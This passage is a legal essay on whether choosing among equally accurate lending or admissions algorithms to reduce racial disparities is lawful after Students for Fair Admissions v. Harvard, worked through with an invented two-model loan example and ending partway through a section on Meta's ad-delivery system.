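# Choosing among algorithms by their racial effects after Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard

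## Two loan models and the law that applies to them

Lenders, employers and schools use statistical models to decide whom to approve, hire or admit. A model that never receives an applicant's race can still approve one racial group far more often than another. Developers who notice this often build several models, compare their results by race, and deploy the one with the smallest gap. The legality of this practice in the United States has been in doubt since 2023, when the Supreme Court struck down college admissions programs that gave weight to an applicant's race in *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard*. Developers say their practice differs because no one's score depends on race. Critics answer that choosing a model this way is itself a decision made because of race.

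In this invented example, a lender has 1,000 applicants, 600 white and 400 Black, and two models that predict who will repay. Neither model uses race. Each approves 500 people and predicts correctly for 800 of the 1,000. Model A approves 360 white and 140 Black applicants. Its selection rate, the share of a group's applicants who get a loan, is 60% for white applicants and 35% for Black applicants, so the ratio of the Black rate to the white rate is 0.58. Model B approves 330 white and 170 Black applicants, which makes the rates 55% and 42.5% and the ratio 0.77. The lender picks Model B because the gap between its selection rates is smaller.

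No score under Model B depends on race, so a white applicant and a Black applicant with identical files get the same answer. But B approves 30 fewer white applicants than A does, so B refuses at least 30 white applicants whom A would approve. The number is higher if B also approves some white applicants whom A would refuse. By the same reasoning, at least 30 Black applicants whom A would refuse get a loan under B.

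### How equally accurate models come to differ

Each model is wrong about 200 people, but not necessarily the same 200. Many models can predict equally well overall while deciding individual cases differently, which computer scientists call model multiplicity. *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (Black, Koepke and colleagues, 2024) counts two models as equivalent when their performance on the same test data differs by less than a threshold suited to the task. When accuracy is less than perfect, the same number of errors can be spread over a population in more than one way, and some ways harm one group more than another.

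One more assumption makes the mechanism visible. Suppose that 345 of the white applicants and 155 of the Black applicants would in fact repay. The two models could then reach their totals like this:

| | A, white | A, Black | B, white | B, Black |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Would repay, approved | 295 | 105 | 280 | 120 |
| Would repay, refused | 50 | 50 | 65 | 35 |
| Would default, approved | 65 | 35 | 50 | 50 |
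| Would default, refused | 190 | 210 | 205 | 195 |

Both models make 115 mistakes about white applicants and 85 about Black applicants, but the kinds of mistake differ. Model A gives more of its undeserved approvals to white applicants, and Model B refuses 15 more white applicants who would have repaid than A does. A perfect model would approve 345 white and 155 Black applicants, a ratio of 0.67, which lies between the two models' ratios. On these numbers, neither model can be treated as the true ranking and the other as a departure from it, though different repayment figures would put one of them closer to the true ranking.

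The perfect model also shows the limit of multiplicity, because it has no errors to redistribute. Black and colleagues concede that a baseline model (the one a firm uses or would otherwise use) with few errors and a large gap in selection rates leaves little room for improvement. They still maintain that there is almost always a less discriminatory algorithm, or LDA, meaning a model that serves the same purpose about as well as the baseline but with a smaller gap. Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2024), in *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?*, strengthen the mathematical support for that claim. Each group's size and repayment rate limit which combinations of accuracy and disparity are possible, but they found that lower-disparity models exist within those limits in most reasonable settings.

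A lender can't readily check whether two models are equally accurate on new applicants, because it never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid, and it may wait years to learn about the rest. So the figure of 800 correct answers has to come from past borrowers, while the racial gap can be measured immediately among new applicants. Laufer and colleagues show how this can mislead with a deliberately absurd rule that approves exactly those past applicants who repaid and approves every new applicant. The rule is perfectly accurate on the old data and has no racial gap on the new data, but it is useless. They conclude that a court comparing two models has to project how each would perform on new applicants, and that no purely numerical test can do that. In the example, the claim that B is as accurate as A is therefore a forecast, which someone who objects to B can dispute.

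### Whom the laws bind

The Equal Protection Clause of the Fourteenth Amendment binds state and local governments, and courts hold the federal government to the same standard through the Fifth Amendment. The clause does not bind private lenders. Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 covers anyone who takes federal money, which is why it applied to admissions at Harvard, a private university. Three other statutes bind private firms whether or not they take federal money. Title VII of the 1964 act covers employers, the Fair Housing Act covers the sale, rental and financing of homes, and the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) covers every kind of credit. A mortgage lender is therefore subject to both the Fair Housing Act and ECOA, while a lender that makes only car or personal loans is subject to ECOA alone.

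All of these laws forbid disparate treatment, which means intentionally treating a person worse because of race. This includes rules that openly use race and neutral-looking rules that serve as a cover for discrimination. ECOA protects "any applicant", so a white applicant can sue under it just as a Black applicant can.

Disparate impact is the other kind of claim, and it needs no bad intent. It concerns an unjustified difference in outcomes between groups that a neutral practice causes. The Supreme Court first recognised it in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), a case about job requirements, and Congress wrote it into Title VII in 1991. As Black and colleagues set it out, a claim runs in three steps:

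1. The person suing shows that a practice produces a disparity between groups.
2. The firm can answer with a legitimate business justification for the practice.
3. Even then the firm can lose, if the person suing shows that an alternative would serve the same ends with less disparate impact.

Suppose the lender had kept Model A. A rejected Black applicant could point to the gap between 60% and 35%. The lender would reply that A predicts repayment and is right in four cases out of five. Under this doctrine, the applicant could overcome that defense by producing Model B, which makes as many loans with as few errors and a smaller gap.

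Lawyers disagree about who has to find the less discriminatory alternative. The usual reading leaves this third step to the plaintiff. Black and colleagues argue that this makes little sense for algorithms, because a rejected applicant has neither the data nor the software to build a rival model, while the firm's developers routinely try dozens of versions. They want the law to require a reasonable search before a firm deploys a model with disparate effects. An early federal appeals court decision gives them some support. Soon after *Griggs*, the court held in *Robinson v. Lorillard Corp.* that an employer pleading business necessity had to show there was no acceptable alternative with less racial impact. But in 1975 the Supreme Court described the third step as the plaintiff's burden, and most courts have followed it since.

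### Where disparate-impact claims survive

The reach of disparate impact is in dispute in 2026, most sharply in credit. On April 22 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which writes the rules under ECOA, reversed a position that federal regulators had held since the 1970s. The CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026) states that ECOA does not allow disparate-impact claims. The Bureau bases this reading on the wording of the statutes. Title VII forbids certain practices that "otherwise adversely affect" a worker's status, and the Fair Housing Act forbids acts that "otherwise make unavailable" a dwelling. Both phrases refer to consequences, and ECOA, which makes it unlawful to discriminate "on the basis of" race, has no similar phrase.

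That argument is serious, but it has a weak point. In *Inclusive Communities* (2015), the Supreme Court upheld disparate-impact claims under the Fair Housing Act, including under its section on real-estate lending, which, like ECOA, has no wording about consequences. The Bureau replies that this section sits beside an exemption for property appraisers that would be pointless unless such claims existed, and that ECOA has nothing comparable. The Supreme Court has never decided whether ECOA allows disparate-impact claims. By the Bureau's count, two appeals courts have found that it does, though the Supreme Court vacated one of those decisions on other grounds, and two more have assumed so without deciding.

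The rule took effect on July 21. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in its guide for lenders, *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026), called it unclear whether courts will accept the Bureau's reading. On October 29 the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers sued to overturn the rule, according to Rouzer's *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (2026), written for the National Consumer Law Center, which represents the plaintiffs with the Legal Defense Fund. It was the second such suit, according to Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules*.

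Elsewhere the federal government is withdrawing regulations, but the statutes have not changed. In January, the federal housing department proposed rescinding its disparate-impact rules (HUD, 2026). The *Inclusive Communities* decision would still stand, but courts would have to judge disparate-impact claims without the department's three-step test (Lehman, 2026, *What HUD's Disparate Impact Proposal Means for Housing Justice*). Title VI is different because the Supreme Court held in 2001 that the statute itself reaches only intentional discrimination. The disparate-impact rules under it came from agencies, which can rescind them. The Justice Department did so in December 2025 (National Apartment Association, 2026, *Federal Regulatory Changes Seek to Limit Disparate Impact Liability*), and the Education Department followed in July 2026 (ABC News, 2026, *Education Department rescinds disparate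 impact rule*).

Many states have their own disparate-impact laws. In September the Attorneys General of Massachusetts and 13 other states wrote in their *Multistate Guidance on Antidiscrimination Protections* that neither the President nor a federal agency can rewrite laws enacted by Congress or a state. New Jersey had gone further in December 2025 with a detailed regulation, which the Mortgage Bankers Association has sued to block. Romero (2026) summarises the complaint in *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*. The association argues that New Jersey makes a home lender prove that no less discriminatory alternative existed, so the safest course is a race-conscious choice, but federal law forbids lenders to consider race. Romero wrote the day after the association filed, before any judge had ruled.

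The hypothetical lender is in the same position. If it keeps Model A, it risks a disparate-impact suit wherever the law still allows that claim. If it switches to Model B, a white applicant whom Model A would have approved may allege disparate treatment.

### Strict scrutiny and the choice of Model B

Most government rules need only a rational connection to a legitimate aim. When the government classifies people by race, courts apply strict scrutiny, which few measures survive. The government must show that the classification is narrowly tailored to serve a compelling interest.

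A challenger can trigger strict scrutiny by showing either an express racial classification or a discriminatory purpose behind a rule that never mentions race. An express racial classification is a rule or decision that treats a person differently according to that person's race, even if the motives are good. Officials have a discriminatory purpose when they adopt a rule because of its adverse effect on a racial group, not merely in spite of it. This test comes from a 1979 case about job preferences for veterans.

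If a state housing agency ran the two models and chose B, its lawyers would have to defend that choice on both classification and purpose. On classification, they would argue that the formula doesn't include race, and the challenger would point to the spreadsheet of approvals by race that the agency consulted before choosing. As for purpose, the agency clearly wanted the smaller gap, but it is much harder to say whether wanting more Black approvals amounts to wanting fewer white ones.

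A private lender does not face strict scrutiny, but ECOA raises a similar question. The CFPB's new commentary keeps one kind of neutral practice unlawful, the use of criteria that work as proxies for race and that a lender designs or applies "with the intention of advantaging or disadvantaging individuals" because of race. The word "advantaging" is a concern for any lender that picks B. A defender of B can reasonably reply that a proxy stands in for race, whereas B ranks people by predicted repayment and does it as well as A. Lenders also asked the Bureau to confirm that they may still check their own results with proxy analysis, which estimates applicants' race from other data. The Bureau declined to add any such assurance to the rule.

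The Bureau defended the rule by arguing that disparate-impact liability pushes lenders to treat otherwise similar people differently by race. That argument fits a lender with separate cut-offs for Black and white applicants better than it fits model B, which gives applicants with identical files the same answer. Opponents of the rule also argued that credit is not zero-sum in the way college places are. It looks zero-sum in the example because both models stop at 500 approvals. A lender with more money to lend could approve the extra Black applicants as well as everyone model A would have approved, but it would have more defaults.

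Much of the disagreement depends on which hypothetical a court considers. If one refused applicant's race were changed and the rest of the file stayed the same, B would still refuse the loan, because race does not affect any score. But race did determine which model the lender chose. If the two models' racial results were swapped, so that A had the smaller gap, the lender would choose A, and at least 30 white applicants refused by B would get loans.

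The lender chose among neutral means, which are rules that do not mention or use anyone's race. The choice was race-conscious because the lender knew the rules' racial effects and chose partly because of them. That does not settle whether the choice was legal. The law could treat picking B as a racial decision about individuals, a permitted choice of neutral means, or something else.

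## What the Court struck down at Harvard and North Carolina

Students for Fair Admissions (SFFA), a group founded by the activist Edward Blum, sued Harvard and the University of North Carolina (UNC) in November 2014. Both universities won at trial, but the Supreme Court ruled against them on June 29, 2023. The vote was six to three in the UNC case and six to two in the Harvard case, which Justice Jackson did not take part in, according to the law firm Akin Gump's *Supreme Court Releases Landmark College Admissions Decision*. Chief Justice Roberts wrote the majority opinion.

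Both universities gave weight to the race of individual applicants, and neither denied it. The lender that picked Model B gave no weight to any individual applicant's race, so the ruling prohibits its choice only if the Court's reasoning extends beyond the facts of those cases.

### Where race entered the decision

A Harvard application went first to a reader, who rated it for academics, extracurricular activities, athletics and personal qualities and then gave it an overall rating. Salib and Krishnamurthi (2023), in *The Goose and the Gander*, describe the overall rating as a personal judgment about the whole file, in which readers could and did take race into account. A reader could also award a "tip", extra credit for something hard to score, such as what the applicant would add to the racial or ethnic diversity of the class.

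A subcommittee then recommended candidates to the full admissions committee, which made tentative decisions by vote. Before voting, members sometimes received one-page summaries of the make-up, including by race, of the applicant pool and of the class so far. After the votes they received the racial composition of everyone they had tentatively admitted. Harvard said it watched these figures for anomalies and had no quota, but the committee could respond to an anomaly by reconsidering particular candidates, and their race might count when it did. In the last stage, the "lop", officers cut the tentative list to the size of the class. They had four pieces of information about each candidate: legacy status (family ties to Harvard's alumni), recruitment as an athlete, eligibility for financial aid, and race.

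UNC's process was similar. A first reader made a provisional decision, and more senior staff, including a committee, reviewed it. UNC said that race almost never decided whether an applicant was admitted. Neither university kept records of the cases in which it did.

Harvard's monitoring of its totals is the part of its process that most resembles the lender's spreadsheet. But the Harvard committee could then return to an individual file and weigh that person's race again, while the lender replaced one formula with another for all 1,000 applicants and did not adjust any individual's score.

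### The evidence at trial

The Harvard trial lasted three weeks. The Harvard Crimson (2019) reported that Judge Burroughs cleared the university on all four counts: intentional discrimination against Asian Americans, racial balancing, using race as a determinative factor, and failing to explore race-neutral alternatives properly. The judge in the UNC case reached much the same result in a 2021 ruling reproduced by FindLaw, finding that UNC's use of race was narrowly tailored and that SFFA's statistics were not enough to show discrimination.

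SFFA relied almost entirely on statistics, and the expert reports ran to nearly 2,000 pages, but the Chief Justice cited only a few of the figures. Several came from comparisons of applicants the experts had sorted into tenths by academic record. In the second-highest tenth, UNC admitted 83% of Black applicants, 58% of white applicants and 47% of Asian applicants. At Harvard, a Black applicant in the fourth-lowest tenth had a slightly higher chance of admission (12.8%) than an Asian American applicant in the top tenth (12.7%).

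Harvard conceded that race decided the outcome for some applicants, and the trial judge found that it did so for about 45% of the Black and Hispanic students Harvard admitted. At UNC, an expert testified that race explained 1.2% of decisions on in-state applicants and 5.1% of decisions on out-of-state applicants. Justice Jackson argued in dissent that this made race a minor factor. The majority replied that even these percentages came to hundreds, if not thousands, of applicants a year.

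The comparisons by academic record are weaker evidence than they look. Two applicants in the same tenth may differ in their essays, recommendations and family circumstances, and an admissions officer may find the same test score more impressive from a student who faced more obstacles. The law professor Issa Kohler-Hausmann makes this point in *What Did SFFA Ban?* (2024). Even economists who supported SFFA told the Court they knew of no sound statistical method for separating a preference for race in itself from an interest in what race had meant in an applicant's life.

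Model B raises no such puzzle, because race is not among its inputs.

### The majority's reasons

Since both universities admitted to using race, the Court had to decide only whether they could justify it under strict scrutiny. For twenty years the governing case had been *Grutter v. Bollinger* (2003), which let universities treat race as one factor among many to gain the educational benefits of a diverse student body. Under *Grutter*, a university had to review each applicant individually, consider race-neutral alternatives in good faith, avoid undue harm to any racial group and eventually stop using race. Roberts did not formally overrule *Grutter*, but Justice Thomas wrote separately that the majority had effectively overruled it.

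Roberts objected first to the universities' goals of training future leaders, exposing students to diverse viewpoints and building understanding across racial lines. He called these goals "commendable" but too vague for a court to test. He reasoned that judges can tell whether a prison must separate inmates by race to prevent violence, or whether a remedy has undone the effects of past segregation, but not when a university has produced enough cross-racial understanding. He also objected to Harvard and UNC's racial categories, which put South Asians and East Asians in one group and had no clear place for applicants from the Middle East. A class could satisfy these categories without being diverse in any way that served the universities' goals.

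The majority also found that race worked against some applicants. A federal appeals court had found that Harvard's use of race cut the number of Asian Americans it admitted by 11.1%. Roberts wrote that college admissions are "zero-sum", so a benefit to some applicants comes at the expense of others. He added that valuing students for their race alone stereotypes them, because it assumes that people of one race think alike.

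Finally, neither program had an end point. In *Grutter*, the Court had expected racial preferences to be unnecessary within 25 years, but twenty years later the universities had no date or benchmark for ending them. The majority noted that Black students made up between 10.0% and 11.7% of those Harvard admitted to the classes of 2009 to 2018. It took such steady figures as evidence of a commitment to numbers that came close to racial balancing, which the Court had forbidden in earlier cases.

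If a state agency had to defend Model B under strict scrutiny, it would do better than Harvard on some of these points and worse on others. The agency's aim is measurable, since anyone can calculate the gap between two selection rates. Using B also requires no assumption about what a Black applicant thinks or has lived through. But the agency would struggle to say when it would stop, because developers can look for a model with a smaller gap every time they retrain. If it searched until the selection rates reached a fixed ratio, it would find a charge of racial balancing harder to rebut.

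The objection that race worked as a "negative" depends on what the outcome is compared with. Kohler-Hausmann illustrates the difficulty with UNC's own tuition, which is about $9,000 for state residents and $39,000 for everyone else. Whether the state favours residents or penalises outsiders depends on which price one treats as normal. Someone objecting to Model B would compare it with Model A, which approves 30 more white applicants. But a lender that ignored race would have had no reason to prefer A, because the two models are equally accurate. If it had tossed a coin, white applicants could have expected 345 approvals on average, so the choice of B lost them 15 approvals rather than 30. That is still a loss, but anyone who measures it has to justify the baseline they use.

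### Essays and the warning about indirect means

Near the end of his opinion, Roberts wrote that universities may still consider "an applicant's discussion of how race affected his or her life". A university may reward a student who overcame discrimination, as long as the reward is for the student's courage and determination. It must treat the student as an individual with particular experiences, not as a member of a race.

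Roberts warned, however, that universities may not use essays "or other means" to rebuild the system the Court had just struck down. He supported this with a line from *Cummings v. Missouri*, an 1867 case about a loyalty oath: "what cannot be done directly cannot be done indirectly."

SFFA emphasized the Court's warning more than its permission. Within 12 days it had written to 150 universities, demanding that they tell their staff not to use essays to find out an applicant's race or to give a benefit based on it. Some commentators also treated the results of admissions as suspicious. The law professor John Yoo accepted that new essay questions about identity seemed consistent with the ruling, but said that courts would not be fooled if Harvard's racial make-up then stayed within three or four points of its old level. Kohler-Hausmann questions that inference. An unchanged class might show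 that admissions officers had carried on as before, or that the essays had given them good reasons to admit much the same people. Treating the result as proof that they carried on as before assumes that there is a correct racial make-up from which the class has departed.

The phrase "other means" is broad enough to include a formula. A university would be doing indirectly what Harvard did directly if it barred race from its model but added a variable that did not predict academic success and served only to identify Black applicants. The warning fits that case better than it fits Model B, which is a forecast of repayment and not a stand-in for race. A challenger would have to show that B's extra approvals of Black applicants did not come just from a different, equally good way of predicting who repays.

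### Race-neutral routes to diversity

Several Justices in the majority said that universities could pursue diversity by race-neutral means. Justice Gorsuch's concurrence relied on a simulation SFFA had submitted as evidence. In that simulation, Harvard could nearly reproduce the racial make-up of its class if it gave applicants from poor families a tip half the size of the one it gave recruited athletes and stopped favouring the children of donors, alumni and faculty. Justice Kavanaugh quoted an earlier opinion by Justice Scalia, which said that governments may undo the effects of past discrimination in many ways that don't classify people by race. Justice Thomas also argued that race-neutral policies could bring the same benefits as racial preferences without the strife.

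The dissenters thought these race-neutral methods inadequate. Justice Sotomayor, joined by Justices Kagan and Jackson, wrote that the Constitution's guarantee of equality "can be enforced through race-conscious means", in a passage that JD Supra quotes. She pointed to California and Michigan, where minority enrollment at leading public universities fell after voters banned racial preferences. Both trial judges had also found that neutral methods would not achieve the universities' goals. The majority held that those goals were too poorly defined to justify using race, and did not rest its decision on a finding that neutral methods would achieve them.

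Whether an institution may adopt neutral methods for a racial reason matters more for Model B than whether those methods work. SFFA's position on this was unclear. Its lawyers endorsed plans that admit the top students from every high school, and one said that such plans account for residential segregation in a race-neutral way. They suggested that Harvard measure family wealth instead of income because that would lead it to admit more Black students. Yet when Roberts asked whether a state could adopt a neutral policy to reach a certain level of minority students, SFFA's lawyer said that there would probably be a problem if racial diversity were the "sole exclusive reason". If it were one reason among several, the university would have to show that it would have pursued the policy anyway.

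The lender would have trouble defending its choice under that test, because it chose B because of the racial gap. It can say that it wanted to avoid a disparate-impact suit, but that reason also concerns racial effects, so it could not claim that it would have chosen B without them.

The test would also rule out most of what SFFA recommended. A university that switches from income to wealth because the switch will admit more Black students has acted for a racial reason, just as the lender did. *Grutter* required universities to look for neutral ways of achieving diversity before they turned to race. That requirement would make little sense if adopting a neutral method for that purpose were unlawful. But neither a lawyer's suggestions at oral argument nor concurrences bind the Court. They show that several Justices were comfortable with neutral means in 2023, which is some evidence, but no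 guarantee, of how those Justices would view Model B.

### What counts as acting on race

The Court did not have to say what using race means, because the universities acknowledged that they used it. An early summary by the Congressional Research Service, *The Supreme Court Strikes Down Affirmative Action at Harvard* (2023), left the question out for the same reason. Roberts wrote that admissions had "depended" on race or "turned on" it, that officers could "consider" it and that decisions were "based on" it. He defined none of these terms, and in her article Kohler-Hausmann tries to work out what they could mean.

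She sets aside the most literal answer, that officials must never know an applicant's race. SFFA itself did not ask for that, and an officer who reads an essay about racial discrimination will usually learn the writer's race. The lender also had to know or estimate applicants' race to compare the two models, and on any plausible reading of the decision, having that data is not itself a violation.

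On a narrow reading, the decision bars officials from giving weight to an applicant's race when they judge that applicant. This covers the reader's rating, the tip and the lop, which the Court struck down. SFFA's lawyers often described their complaint this way, as an objection to a preference that an applicant could get by ticking a box. The Court's passage on essays complicates this reading because it lets admissions officers consider what race has meant in an applicant's life. Kohler-Hausmann doubts that anyone can separate race "itself" from its meaning, and she argues that the majority was really sorting good racial inferences from bad ones without saying how. Model B avoids this difficulty and passes under the narrow reading, because its developers didn't design it to use either an applicant's race itself or what race has meant in the applicant's life.

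A broad reading bars any decision in which race was a reason, including the choice of a general policy. An institution could break this rule without knowing any applicant's race, by adopting a test or formula to change the racial make-up of the people it selects. Model B fails on this reading because the lender chose it to reduce a racial gap. The direction of the change makes no difference, so Model A would also fail if a lender picked it to approve more white applicants.

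Supporters of the broad reading can quote the majority's sentence that "Eliminating racial discrimination means eliminating all of it", although it leaves open which acts are racial discrimination. They can also cite the Court's hostility to racial balancing, which concerns an institution's aims as well as its methods. Kohler-Hausmann concludes that the majority opinion does not decide the matter. Some of the Justices' remarks suggest that they would reject the broad reading for now, but she thinks they could adopt it later, in line with one interpretation of the Court's 2009 decision on a firefighter exam in New Haven.

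The case itself better supports the narrow reading, which describes what Harvard and UNC did and leaves room for the neutral methods that the concurring Justices recommended. Some opponents of affirmative action also spoke as if the Court had not yet decided whether neutral rules were lawful. Education Week's *Supreme Court Ends Affirmative Action in College Admissions* (2023) quotes the Pacific Legal Foundation, which was then challenging the admissions policy of a selective public high school in Virginia. The foundation said that the Court had ended the explicit use of race, and called proxies for race "the next step".

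If courts adopt the broad reading, it will affect developers more than universities. Salib and Krishnamurthi predicted that the ruling would change little on campus, because holistic admissions leave no record of why any particular student got in. They argue that statistics alone cannot prove intentional discrimination under the Constitution, so a university that stops talking about race has little to fear. That is too strong as a general rule, since courts also infer intent from circumstantial evidence, but developers do leave a clearer record than universities. A developer who searches for a less discriminatory algorithm produces a table of candidate models with the racial gap of each, and often a memo explaining the choice. These documents would be very strong evidence for a plaintiff who has to prove that race was a reason for the choice.

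### Whom the ruling binds

The ruling covered Harvard, a private university, although a common reply to worries about Model B is that it covers only governments. The Equal Protection Clause does bind only governments, but Harvard lost under Title VI. The Court had long read that statute as forbidding the same racial classifications as the Clause, and no party asked it to reconsider, so the majority judged Harvard by constitutional standards. Any private body that takes federal funds, college or not, could face the same argument.

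Justice Gorsuch, joined by Justice Thomas, went further and argued that Title VI is stricter than the Equal Protection Clause. Title VI forbids discrimination "on the ground of race" in federally funded programs and contains no exception for compelling interests. Anderson (2024), in *Race-Conscious Admissions and Equal Protection in Higher Education*, notes that on this view a racial distinction could survive strict scrutiny and still violate the statute. Gorsuch also compared this wording with Title VII, which forbids employers to discriminate "because of such individual's race", and called the two provisions "essentially identical". If he is right, even private employers that receive no federal money are subject to a rule at least as strict as the one the Court applied to Harvard.

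Only two Justices signed that opinion, and the majority did not adopt it. Within a day of the decision, the Congressional Research Service advised that the ruling does not control employment, grants or contracts. Anderson adds that the Court had never accepted diversity as a justification for racial preferences outside higher education, so the ruling had no such precedent to overturn. Judges have still borrowed the ruling's reasoning. In July 2023 a federal court in Tennessee cited the lack of an end point when it blocked certain preferences in federal contracting, and in March 2024 a court in Texas quoted the decision in holding that a federal agency could not reserve its help for minority business owners. Both cases involved explicit racial preferences by the federal government. The Supreme Court has since used the decision in *Louisiana v. Callais*, a case about a voting map, and the Justice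 Department has used it in an opinion on hiring tests.

Neither the Clause nor Title VI covers a private lender that receives no federal funds, so only the Fair Housing Act and ECOA remain. A court that followed Gorsuch might read their bans on racial discrimination as strictly as he reads Title VII's, and the lender's good motives would then be no defense. But he relied on the phrase "such individual's race", which is about the person who was harmed, and under Model B the lender would also have refused a Black applicant with the same file. A white applicant who sued would therefore need to argue that the lender discriminated when it chose the formula, and *Students for Fair Admissions* does not resolve whether that choice counts as discrimination.

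## Models that take race into account in scoring people

A Harvard admissions officer could weigh an applicant's race when judging that applicant. Some techniques that computer scientists have developed to narrow racial gaps do much the same with a formula, so the Harvard ruling threatens them far more than the choice of Model B. A developer can feed race into the score, give each racial group its own cutoff, or use estimates of people's race to steer results toward a target. Other developers use race only when building a model, not when scoring people with it, and this approach is harder to classify.

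### Race as an input

Part of the case for including race comes from an experiment on college admissions. In *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms*, Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2019) used a federal survey that followed a nationally representative sample of students from eighth grade in 1988 until 2000. They kept the 4,274 white and 469 Black students who had attended a four-year college. They used high-school data, including standardized test results, to predict each student's college performance, and counted a grade point average below 2.75 as low.

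They compared three models. One left race out, one used data adjusted so that Black and white students had the same average on every high-school measure, and one included race as an input. With each model, they ranked Black and white students separately, then calculated how the share of low grades in the admitted class would change as a college went further down the list of Black students. When they held that share at 14%, Black students made up 7% of the class under the race-blind model, 11% under the model with adjusted data and 19% under the race-aware model. Black students were about 10% of the sample.

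All three simulations used race to select students, because they drew from separate lists. The rise from 7% to 19% therefore came mainly from the race-aware model being better at ranking Black students against one another.

The race-aware model ranked Black students better because high-school measures predicted college grades differently for Black and white students. Suppose a model predicts grades as *a* + *b* × test score + *c* × school marks. A race-blind model must use the same three numbers for everyone, and in data with nine white students for every Black student, those numbers will mostly fit the white students. If test scores matter more for white students and school marks matter more for Black students, the model will wrongly rank a Black student with high test scores and middling marks above one with middling test scores and high marks. Adding race lets the model use different numbers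 for each group. A different *a* would only move all Black students up or down together, but different values of *b* and *c* change their order. In the survey data, the race-blind model placed some Black students in the second-riskiest tenth when they belonged in the safest tenth.

In *Affirmative Algorithms*, Ho and Xiang (2020) give a hypothetical reason for such differences. If minority students avoid elective computer science courses because they feel unwelcome, the number of these courses on a résumé will be a weaker indicator of ability for them than for other students.

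The experiment shows that race can help a model interpret other data, but it is weaker evidence of how large the gain would be today. It simulated admissions for one generation of students, 469 people is a small sample for estimating a separate pattern, and the grades came only from people who had gone to college.

A model that takes race into account makes a racial classification, whatever its benefits, because changing only an applicant's race would change the score. Courts were hostile to accuracy as an excuse long before 2023. Ho and Xiang point to *Craig v. Boren*, in which the Supreme Court rejected a higher drinking age for men even though police had arrested 2% of young men for drunk driving and only 0.18% of young women. They also cite decisions that stopped pension plans from charging women more, or paying them less, because women live longer on average. Kleinberg and his co-authors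 expected courts to be very uncomfortable with race as an input, but thought this discomfort might well be a mistake.

Accurate racial statistics can also hurt minorities. Many American courts still use tables of life expectancy and income by race to set damages for injury or death. In *United States v. Bedonie*, an economist multiplied a Native American man's lost income by 0.58, because Native American men earned on average 58% of what white men did. The judge then asked for a figure that ignored race. The economist had done thousands of such calculations but had never received that request in a wrongful-death case.

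*Race-Conscious Damages Calculations After SFFA*, a note in the *Texas Law Review*, argues that racial tables for calculating damages can't survive the Harvard ruling. The majority in that case rejected the argument that an accurate picture of an applicant had to include race because race still shapes people's lives. The note also relies on a statement that Justice Alito, joined by Justice Thomas, issued a day after the ruling in a case about scarce COVID-19 treatments. Alito wrote that governments may not use race as "a convenient or rough proxy for another trait". A model that uses race to predict grades or repayment fits that description closely. The statement accompanied an order declining to hear the case, so it binds no one, and the universities in the Harvard case had not been making statistical forecasts. But a court that threw out racial tables because they lower a Black child's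 award would struggle to explain why a formula may use race to raise a Black student's predicted grades.

### A separate cutoff for each group

A developer can also leave the scores unchanged and change the threshold each group must reach. In *Algorithmic Fairness*, Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2018) recommended first building the most accurate predictor, with race as an input, and then adjusting the thresholds to reflect any preference for equity.

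One common target is "equal opportunity", which requires the model to approve the same share of applicants who would repay in each group. In the lender's example, Model A approves 295 of the 345 white applicants who would repay, or 86%, and 105 of the 155 Black applicants who would repay, or 68%. The lender could lower the cutoff for Black applicants until it approved about 133 of those 155. It would then also approve more Black applicants who default, and refuse some white applicants with higher scores than some Black applicants it approved. Model B comes close to this target with a single cutoff, approving 81% of the white applicants who would repay and 77% of the Black applicants who would.

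Lowering one group's cutoff by 20 points has the same effect as adding 20 points to that group's scores. The University of Michigan added 20 points to minority applicants' scores on a 150-point admissions scale, and the Supreme Court struck the system down in *Gratz v. Bollinger* (2003). Ho and Xiang found no functional difference between Michigan's points and racial cutoffs in a loan model, and concluded that such cutoffs would also violate ECOA.

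In the 1980s, public employment offices referred people to jobs based on their scores on a Labor Department exam, the General Aptitude Test Battery. The department realised that ranking people by raw score would produce large racial disparities, so it converted each score into a percentile within the test-taker's own racial group. A raw score of 300 might put a white candidate at the 45th percentile and a Black candidate at the 83rd. After a political fight, Congress banned this "race-norming" in the Civil Rights Act of 1991, long before Students for Fair Admissions. Section 703(l) of Title VII now forbids employers to adjust scores, use different cutoffs, or otherwise alter the results of "employment related tests" on the basis of race.

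Bent (2020), in *Is Algorithmic Affirmative Action Legal?*, argues that the ban does not cover machine learning. Elsewhere in Title VII, Congress used the broader phrase "employment practice", and in 1991 its members were debating ability tests like the Labor Department's. On Bent's reading, a high-school average is not a test, so an employer with a valid affirmative action plan could interview white applicants with an average of 3.0 and minority applicants with 2.75.

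That is plausible for a model that ranks résumés, but much less so for one that scores answers to an online assessment. Courts have also applied the ban to more than separate cutoffs. In 2001 a federal appeals court said that adjusting scores to give each racial group the same average would be race-norming. Kleinberg and his co-authors adjusted the high-school measures this way in their second model, so an employer that did the same to applicants' test scores would probably break the law. An employer whose model falls outside section 703(l) is still subject to Title VII's general ban on disparate treatment.

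### Estimated race in Meta's ad system

Meta, the owner of Facebook, has used estimates of race on a far larger scale than any admissions office. In June 2022 the Justice Department sued the company under the Fair Housing Act, alleging that the algorithms that determine who sees housing ads relied partly on race, sex and other protected traits. A court approved a settlement within a week. According to the Justice Department's *United States v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* case page, Meta paid a civil penalty of $115,054, the maximum at the time, gave up one targeting tool and agreed to build the Variance Reduction System. Meta chose to extend the system to job and credit ads.

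*External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (Imana, Shen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta's system works. Users state their own gender, and Meta estimates their race from surname and zip code. The system then compares the people who see an ad with the people who could have seen it, meaning those who fit the advertiser's criteria and saw any ad on Meta in the past 30 days.

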